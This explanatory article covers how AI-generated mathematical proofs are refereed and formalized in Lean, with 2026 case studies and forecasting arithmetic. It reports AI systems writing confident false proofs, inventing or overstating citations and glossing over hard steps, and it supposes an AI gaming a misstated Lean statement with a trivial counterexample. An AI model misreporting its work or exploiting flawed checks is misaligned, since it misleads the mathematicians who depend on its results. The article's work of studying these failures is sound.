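# Checking AI-generated mathematical proofs and forecasting what AI can do in mathematics

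## What a proof is, how it is checked, and what AI systems have proved

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from agreed starting points, called axioms, using only steps of logic. A statement with a proof is called a theorem, and one that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved is called a conjecture. The most famous conjecture was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859 and which describes how prime numbers thin out along the number line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, the developers and volunteers behind the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct in *Lean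 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI systems now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so how to check these proofs has become an urgent question. It has also become hard to predict what the systems will prove next, and forecasters who try to estimate the probabilities also need to know how a proof will be checked.

### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Most proofs are prose proofs, written in ordinary mathematical language and judged by human readers. Here is a complete prose proof that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number k, so it equals 2k + 1. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also one more than twice a whole number.

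Even this short argument leaves something to the reader, who has to do the algebra and notice that 2k² + 2k is a whole number. Research papers leave far more, because mathematicians skip steps that a specialist could fill in and rely on other papers that they may not have checked. No researcher can verify everything that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes. This usually works, but when it fails, the error can last. An influential 1996 paper asserted that the six-dimensional sphere cannot carry what geometers call a complex structure. Experts now think the paper is wrong, because an AI model produced such a structure in August 2026. Kakaes recounts this in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

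A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. Its author writes it in a computer language so exact that software can check every inference. The software is called a proof assistant, and the one that most AI-generated formal proofs use is Lean. Here is an example two lines long, adapted from one in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_flip (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
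  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem `and_flip` and states that, for any propositions A and B, "A and B" implies "B and A" (∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies"). The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function that takes any proof of the first claim and returns a proof of the second. Here the function takes `h`, a proof of "A and B", which is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B. It returns the right half followed by the left half. If the halves were not swapped, Lean would reject the file because a proof of A would appear where the statement requires a proof of B.

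Software can check the second line against the first, but it cannot check whether the first line says what the author meant to prove, so a person has to read that line. For a long proof, this still saves a lot of reading. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that, given a formal proof from a stranger, she would need to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement. The statement can be far shorter than the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal definition of the hypothesis, which takes up two lines, while Alpöge's code has 17 million.

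### Lean, Mathlib, the kernel and autoformalization

Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, began Lean in 2013 as a tool for verifying software. Mathematicians adopted it later, although older proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar could also check the logic of a proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a non-profit that de Moura co-founded in 2023, now develops Lean.

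Mathematicians took up Lean largely because of Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, which volunteers have been building since 2017. The Xena Project, a group at Imperial College London that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, says that they cannot get anywhere without it. Someone proving a theorem about prime numbers can import Mathlib's definition of a prime and the many facts that others have already proved about primes. Human reviewers have also gone over the library's definitions, so a theorem stated only in Mathlib's terms is much easier to vet than one whose author has defined every term from scratch.

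Lean is a large program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, decides whether a finished formal proof follows the rules of Lean's logic. Lean also includes commands called tactics, some of which search for a proof by themselves. One of them, `grind`, proves the two-line theorem above with no further help. A bug in a tactic could produce a faulty proof, but the kernel would still check it. The kernel checks an AI model's proof in the same way. The model may guess or try thousands of bad arguments, but the kernel examines only the proof the model finally submits.

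The kernel is itself software, and Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written independent checkers in several programming languages to do the kernel's job. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Even if all of them accept a proof, that shows only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*. If those are wrong, or the theorem's statement does not match its intended meaning, a valid formal proof can establish the wrong thing.

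For most of Lean's history, the obstacle to formalizing proofs was the labour involved. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* in 2025 that formalizing a single page of a textbook proof took days or even weeks, even when all the necessary concepts were already in the library. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Autoformalization, in which AI translates prose mathematics into a formal language, changed that. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the start-up Axiom Math announced in autumn 2026 that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines per page. At three days a page, the low end of van Doorn's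 estimate, one person would have needed about 90 working years.

An AI-generated result may reach the public in either form or both. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with a Lean version and 166 pages of prose. Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they had so far learned little from the prose. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no full prose version, only a four-page note, so the code still has to be translated into something a person can follow.

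### What AI systems have proved, 2024 to 2026

AI systems first succeeded at school competition problems. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works in Lean, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an unofficial gold for solving five problems, although the IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate their methods. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five. Within months AI was also helping to solve open problems, at first from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, settled one for which Erdős had offered $1,000, using a Lean proof written by ChatGPT, according to slides by de Moura. In January 2026 people working with AI proved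 and formalized several more. Early that year a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve number 1196, which had been open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing time. In May Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems.

From July 2026, AI systems tackled conjectures on which specialists had spent careers. Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had that month proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks more than half a century old. In August Alpöge announced, in a paper written with Claude, a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had looked for since 1947. On 8 September OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In October it released about 700 manuscripts, including a proof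 of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis and another, on Landau–Siegel zeros, which a Cambridge undergraduate had cut to three pages by early November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. On 26 October OpenAI claimed an existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics beneath particle physics. The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of Valiant's 1979 conjecture on the limits of efficient computation with polynomials, and a day later OpenAI claimed to have found the exact growth rate of the work needed to multiply large matrices. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covers both. In early December Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reported that researchers using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had proved the three-dimensional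 case of Hadwiger's conjecture, that eight smaller copies of any convex solid can cover it. That claim deserves more caution than the others because it comes from a brief item on a general news site.

Proofs credited to AI vary in how much humans contributed and in how fully they have been checked. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on Navier–Stokes and had its proof after 88 hours, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the strategy owed much to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, and then Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". Several independent checkers have accepted the Riemann proof. A second Navier–Stokes paper, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted on the same day, depends on a numerical certificate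 that they had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared.

### Forecasts, and what settles them

A forecast about AI in mathematics attaches a probability to a claim such as "an AI system will prove this conjecture by the end of next year". Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a defined group of cases. One convenient group is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each solution. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The seven problems had been open for a combined total of roughly 160 years, so the base rate is about 0.6 percent per problem per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six remaining problems would be solved during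 2026 is a little under 4 percent.

The year brought proofs for two of the six and a claimed proof of part of a third. The arithmetic behind the estimate was correct, but the cases it used were a poor guide because they recorded people working without these systems. Recent failures by the systems themselves would not have been much better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had managed only a partial result on the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, but the full proof came three months later.

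A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question as yes or no. Suppose a forecaster had asked in January 2026 whether an AI system would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of the year. If the criteria required a formal proof, accepted by the kernel and independent checkers, of Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, the answer was yes by 21 November. If they deferred to the Clay Institute, the answer was no, because the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication before it considers a prize, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported. A proof from November 2026 therefore could not count before late 2028. If the criteria required a proof "without human help", people would now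 be arguing about how much Alpöge's choice of approach mattered.

So a forecast that AI will prove something can be settled only once somebody decides that it has been proved, and software can make only part of that decision. In the Yang–Mills case, a group of physicists reviewing OpenAI's work has released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem expressly rules out unless it comes with further properties. If he is right, a forecast that AI would solve the existence part of the problem would resolve to no even if every line of the code were valid.

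## Checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose

When a mathematician submits a prose proof to a journal, the editor asks specialists, called referees, to check it. Referees do catch serious mistakes. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Cambridge in 1993, a referee found a significant flaw that took him another year to repair, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts. But referees are volunteers who learned the job on papers written by people, and AI systems make different mistakes. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own unpublished research, provides a detailed record of these mistakes.

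### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) began by posting ten questions in February. Each came from one author's research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which the author had kept off the internet so that no AI system could look it up. The team encrypted the answers, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the answers on 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, so only an expert can judge a new one.

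The team had already tried the questions on the best public models. According to Scientific American, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. The AI companies did better with their own systems. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and at first believed that six of its proofs were probably right. Within a week, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it no longer believed this of one of the six, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Google DeepMind's system Aletheia released six solutions. Experts agreed that five were correct but could not settle whether the sixth was, according to *RMA* (2026), a paper about another AI system for research mathematics.

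Together, the two companies' systems solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, at least in part. "But they also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage," the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). It was also unclear how much the systems had done alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand some arguments after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts at some problems.

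In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call public models many times, built by teams at UCLA and Princeton and a joint team from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University. The four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems. The organisers sent each solution, without identifying the system that wrote it, to two or three of 30 specialist referees, who graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Revisions counted as minor if a competent mathematician could be trusted to fix the flaw without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly written.

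Based on the referees' reports, five of the 39 solutions were rated essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. The first two groups counted as passes, for a pass rate of 44 percent, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. The pass rate is not a good estimate for mathematics in general, because the organisers picked problems that other AI models had failed in preliminary tests and that had human proofs of at most eight pages.

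### What a referee should look for

The referees' reports on the second batch also show where AI-written proofs tend to go wrong, so a referee can use them to decide what to check. The first check is whether the proof answers the question that was asked. On one problem the UCLA harness proved a different and weaker theorem, and on another the Princeton system argued at length for the wrong answer.

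**Earlier work.** Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands (strips whose ends are joined after a half-twist), which Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved. Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's argument. One followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on his diagrams, without citing it. A human author who did this would face a charge of plagiarism. A referee who misses the original must also check everything from scratch, rather than concentrating on what has changed, and will credit the system with ideas it borrowed. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Nature that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

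Many proofs depend on a single lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a theorem. In Problem 3, a set of coins has weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The problem was to find the values of p for which, with probability at least p, the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least p. The UCLA harness reduced most of the problem to two lemmas, but the referees constructed a counterexample to the first, so the proof failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took the same approach and called the first lemma a known result. The referees thought this very unlikely, because a slightly weaker form of the lemma would already settle a version of a conjecture that nobody has proved.

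Some tests of a lemma take a minute. In problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, the Princeton system stated two inequalities on its first page. A referee multiplied all the side lengths by a number c and saw that one side of each inequality was multiplied by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. The same test disproves the claim that a square's area always exceeds its perimeter, which is true for sides of length 10 but false for sides of length 1.

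**Citations.** ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth of MIT, who had set the problem, and deduced the result from it in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the "quoted" statement was essentially the one to be proved. A referee can find an invention like this by opening the cited paper. But in problem 5, on the long-run behaviour of a heat equation with random noise, ChatGPT made an error that the organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble finding. It cited a real result but used it as though it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Howlett reports that models in the first batch also cited real results as if they were stronger than they are. So a referee has to check both that the cited theorem exists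 and that its exact wording supports the way the proof uses it.

**The hard step.** The First Proof referees complained repeatedly that the AI systems worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the difficult ones, often saying that the claim follows by "standard arguments". ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was pleasant to read, but it spent pages on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant books. A referee can save time by first working out what makes the problem hard, then reading the passage that is supposed to overcome that difficulty before the rest. The First Proof referees had help with this because each problem's author had written down in advance what was new about the human proof and how it worked. Nobody can write such a note for an open problem, and the best substitute is a specialist who knows why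 earlier attempts failed.

### Why good writing no longer helps

Expert referees used to be able to dismiss many false proofs after a page, because people who were bad at mathematics usually also wrote it badly and stressed the wrong things. "AI has broken that signal," Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, told Live Science.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that polished writing can do harm even when the proof is right. Human authors usually leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have plainly rewritten several times. Tao calls these traces "natural friction", and they help readers see where to slow down. An AI system can remove them along with the typos, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

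First Proof's second batch supports his view, and suggests that bad writing is as poor a guide to correctness as good writing. The solution to problem 8 was clearly written but lacked its central argument. On problem 7, the referees agreed that the UCLA harness's solution fell below publication standard, partly because it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, but the mathematics was correct. All three referees also accepted the same harness's proof for problem 6, although one found it hard to check line by line because the technical arguments were tangled and their purpose was not explained. The quality of the writing did affect how long the checking took.

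This matters more because there are already many proofs to check. Tao reports that the online database of Erdős problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. A substantial number of them lack an expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so. According to CERN Courier (2026), the preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before peer review, now threatens to suspend authors for a year if they leave unmistakable traces of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. The policy may deter carelessness, but it will not stop authors from posting a proof with real references and a false lemma.

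### Proofs that AI companies publish themselves

Most of the headline results of 2026 appeared first on company websites, without journal peer review. The time others needed to check them has depended a good deal on the length of the proofs.

OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was an easy case for checking. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. It says that every graph has a collection of loops that together run along every line exactly twice, unless some line is the only connection between two parts of the graph. In the graph formed by a cube's edges, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, because every edge borders two faces. OpenAI released the proof on 10 July. Noga Alon of Princeton remarked that it was surprisingly short, and it combined methods that specialists already knew from earlier attempts. Even so,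 Howlett wrote four days later only that the proof "seems to have settled" the question. OpenAI had told its model to share the work among as many as 64 agents, which is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references but is not an independent check.

In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* says that independent mathematicians verified the argument, and that a November study in *PNAS* reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had reproduced the result by itself in eight attempts. The reproduction is evidence that the AI could do the work without human help, but the mathematicians' reading is stronger evidence that the argument is correct.

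NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that OpenAI calls the October collection of about 700 manuscripts "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers" and warns that some of the results may contain problems. First Proof needed 30 specialists to check 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that ratio, the collection would need about 540 specialists.

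On 24 November OpenAI added a paper on matrix multiplication that shows how much work a single manuscript can give its readers. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n to the power 2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. In October OpenAI claimed that algorithms can get as close as one likes to an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November that none can go lower. More exactly, it claimed that any method needs at least half of n to the power 9/4 multiplications or divisions, with additions counted as free. For n = 10,000 that comes to 500 million, against 100 million entries in the answer. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found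 the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was struck less by the number 2.25 than by the prospect of a proof of a lower limit at any exponent above 2.

The proof works by contradiction. It argues that a faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to shrink the circuits for a seemingly unrelated task, checking lists for repeated items, below their smallest possible size. The proof therefore depends on a lower limit for the size of those circuits. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a news report from the day after publication, describes that limit as already known. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University saw that it was new, and that theorists had been trying to prove something like it since the early 1970s. Every earlier limit for this kind of circuit had grown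 only in proportion to the length of the list. Zamir thinks the new limit may matter more than the matrix theorem. OpenAI had not announced it, and the press picked it up only on 4 December, as Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) recounts. It is hard to imagine a human author mentioning such a result only in passing. The limit is probably the best place to start checking the matrix theorem, because if it is wrong, there is no contradiction.

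OpenAI also published a Lean version of the matrix proof, but it covers only methods that never divide, while the prose proof is meant to cover methods that divide as well. Readers still have to check the wider claim by hand, and on the day of publication nobody had announced an independent check. Kasanmascheff also reports that another mathematician claims the best exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

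OpenAI has itself found a referee for some results. In late October it claimed to have refuted a well-known hypothesis about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be, and it chose Williams to verify the result, according to a post that Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reproduces. He is an obvious choice, since he has tried to refute the strong form of the hypothesis since he was a student, and he has said publicly that he does not believe it. His disbelief is no reason to doubt his judgment, but a second referee who expected the hypothesis to hold would be useful.

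### AI systems as referees

If human referees are scarce, AI systems might do some of the reading. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested this on 21 proofs, most from First Proof's first batch. Experts had judged 11 of the 21 valid and ten invalid. A language model that read each proof as a whole and gave a verdict caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. The two it missed presented false claims in a rigorous-looking form, in areas of mathematics where the model's knowledge was limited. ChatGPT made much the same kind of mistake in problem 5 when it misused a theorem.

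Sun then made the model work more slowly, splitting the proof into steps and trying to write out each one in full. The model sorts what each step relies on into statements from the proof itself, outside results, and trivial background. Every outside result needs a precise citation or a proof. The model may call a step flawed only if it can point to a definite error, such as a false statement, and it must then recheck whether the error is real. It accepts the proof only if every step passes. If it gets stuck and makes no progress in five more rounds, it rejects the proof.

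With this method the model accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify three of the valid ones. In one of these, specialists take for granted that a certain group (a collection of symmetries) can be written as matrices, but the model lacked this convention and did not assume it. The results are encouraging, but Sun designed both the method and the test, and ten invalid proofs are very few. A grader that let through one wrong proof in four on average would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten.

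Tao would use such tools as filters. A journal could save its referees time by automatically flagging submissions with missing attributions or incoherent exposition, but he does not believe human referees can be removed from the process.

### How much a referee's approval is worth

Referees make mistakes, so an accepted proof is only probably correct. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct, based on the referee's error rates and the fraction of submitted proofs that are correct.

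Suppose that 40 of every 100 submissions are correct, a little under the share that passed in First Proof's second batch. Suppose also that a referee accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 20 percent of wrong ones. The second figure is the rate at which Sun's whole-proof grader missed errors, and the first is simply an assumption. The referee will then accept 36 of the 40 correct proofs and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted proof is right is

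0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75 percent.

Suppose a second referee with the same error rates reads the proofs the first accepted. If the two make mistakes independently, the second will accept only 20 percent of the 12 wrong proofs, and the chance that a proof accepted by both is correct rises to 93 percent. The gain is smaller if the second referee tends to miss the same errors as the first, and disappears if they always make the same mistakes.

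| Who has accepted the proof | Correct proofs accepted (of 40) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 60) | Chance that an accepted proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Two referees with independent errors | 32.4 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Two referees, the second missing half of the errors that the first missed | 32.4 | 6 | 84% |
| Two referees with identical errors | 36 | 12 | 75% |

AI referees may not be independent of the systems whose proofs they check. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, the two systems that failed on problem 3 by relying on the same kind of unsupported lemmas, run on the same underlying model. If one had refereed the other's proof, it could easily have accepted a lemma like the one it had used itself. Human referees can also influence one another. First Proof let its referees ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification, and told them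 to reach their own judgments.

The share of submissions that are correct matters just as much. Mathematicians with a public email address receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures, nearly all of them wrong. If 5 percent of submissions are correct, one referee's approval raises the chance that a proof is right to 19 percent, and approval from two independent referees raises it to 52 percent. Getting above 95 percent would take approval from four independent referees, and about a third of correct proofs would fail to get all four approvals.

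## Translating a proof into Lean and checking that the statement is right

Three papers from OpenAI's October release have already been retracted because of a sign error. None of them came with Lean code, and Lean would have rejected a formal proof containing the same error. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who started the Xena Project, thinks translation into Lean helps with the shortage of referees only if somebody asks the right questions about the code. On 12 November 2026, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, he proposed four questions. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error? Does it prove exactly that formal statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

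A big enough computer can compile a Lean proof, and independent checkers can look for proofs that exploit a flaw in Lean. But a person has to read the statement to check that the code proves the right theorem. AI has made translation so easy that this reading can now be the harder part.

### What translation costs

In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had some doubts about the proof, and according to Spektrum nobody else knew the area well enough to settle them. Johan Commelin led the team that translated the proof into Lean by hand, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. After half a year, the team confirmed that the proof was correct. According to slides from Lean (2026), they made only minor corrections and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Perhaps AI systems could also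 translate proofs that they only partly understand.

Early in 2026, an AI system called Gauss formalized Maryna Viazovska's proof of which arrangement of spheres is the densest in eight dimensions, for which she had won a Fields Medal. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan were leading a volunteer project to formalize the proof. The start-up Math, Inc. tried the same proof as a test of Gauss, which produced the whole formalization before the volunteers had finished. The company then gave Gauss only the paper on the 24-dimensional case, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

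Fermat's last theorem gives the clearest comparison of costs, because Buzzard was already formalizing it. He had £1 million to spend over five years and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In September Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized a complete proof, including thousands of pages of earlier work, in 11 days. Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had compiled the code and that it checks out, but he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

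| What AI systems formalized in 2026 | Month announced | Time taken | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | June | 3 weeks | 1.2 million |
| Counterexample to a question of Grothendieck | July | 4 hours | 1,076 |
| Fermat's last theorem | September | 11 days | 13.4 million |
| The Stacks Project | November | not given | about 16 million |
| For comparison: Mathlib, written mostly by volunteers | – | 9 years | 2.3 million |

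Anthropic's model wrote about 1.2 million lines a day, while Mathlib has grown by about 700 a day. But the lines are not equally useful. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sphere-packing volunteers tried to clean up Gauss's code for the eight-dimensional proof, but found starting again easier, still with help from AI.

AI-generated code also tends to be long. Formalizers measure this with the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) put the factor at around 1,000 for some recent AI-assisted work on Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers. The commenter attributed the length to tedious bookkeeping, while another thought that heavy use of AI affects it much more than the subject does.

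Individual mathematicians can now afford to formalize their own papers too. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how to do it with a subscription to a leading AI model. Buzzard said in his introduction to the piece that he would probably not have believed it in 2024.

A proof can be translated into Lean only if Lean has definitions for the concepts the proof uses. When Gauss finished the sphere-packing proofs, a founder of Math, Inc. said that many areas of mathematics still lacked these definitions. Since then, AI systems have begun to write the missing ones. This allows the proofs to be translated, but a theorem may now depend on thousands of lines of definitions that no person has reviewed.

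### The unit distance counterexample

Two translations of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture proved different things. OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026. It uses a deep theorem of number theory, which Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s, to construct sets of points with more pairs at distance one than Erdős thought possible (Xena, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, 2026).

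Less than a week later, Mike Freedman, a Fields Medalist who is now chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence, told Buzzard that its system had autoformalized the entire paper. Buzzard and Thomas Browning, a postdoctoral researcher who works with him, read the code and found that it proved only that if the theorem from the 1960s is true, there is a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. That was a faithful translation of the new argument. But Lean had not checked the proof of the older theorem, which takes more than 100 pages and needs global class field theory, a large body of number theory that Buzzard had thought was years from being formalized.

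On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had guided ChatGPT to produce a version that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's new model, Sol, had written it in three weeks. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because a Lean file is a program and can delete other files. Xena reports that he found real proofs of hard theorems from class field theory in the code.

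The May version was useful because specialists already accepted the older theorem it assumed. It would have misled only someone who heard that the paper had been "checked in Lean" and did not ask what the formal statement assumed.

### Why a kernel cannot detect a wrong statement

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the paper or what the author meant, because it has access to neither. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* therefore treats translating a statement and translating its proof as separate tasks, and Lean can check only the second.

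Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is a slightly altered version of his example:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The code encodes the statement that for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean compiles it without errors. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author left out the hypothesis that a, b and c are not zero.

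Somebody trying to prove this statement would soon discover the mistake, because no valid proof exists, but somebody trying to refute it might not. An AI system told to prove or disprove it could submit a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 as a counterexample, and the kernel would accept it. People usually notice a mistake that makes a statement harder to prove when the proof fails, so the dangerous mistakes are the ones that make it easier to prove.

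A wrong definition can make a theorem worthless even if its proof is correct. The theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment is that certain mathematical objects, written Ext, are all zero. As the Lean community pointed out after finishing the project, the team could have made the theorem true simply by defining Ext to be 0. One safeguard is to prove other facts about the same definition, such as that Ext is nonzero in a case where mathematicians know it is.

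Changing the order of a statement's parts can also make it easier to prove. Erdős's conjecture was that, for every exponent above 1, a large enough set of n points has fewer than n-to-that-exponent pairs at distance one. Refuting it requires a single exponent above 1 that fails for infinitely many values of n. A formal statement that for each n there is some exponent above 1 that fails would be easy to prove, because each n could use its own exponent, and these could get closer and closer to 1 as n grows. For example, five points can have seven pairs at distance one (Ars Technica, 2026), and 5 to the power 1.2 is about 6.9, so 1.2 would do for n = 5. In Lean the two statements would differ only in whether "there is an exponent" comes before or after "for each n".

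Sometimes the Lean code proves a lesser result than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard says that 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement in itself, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. But a reader who saw the paper and the Lean file together could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

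The 13 percent leaves out files that state the main theorem but get it slightly wrong, so it is not a full error rate. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the release's prose and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways", but give no number.

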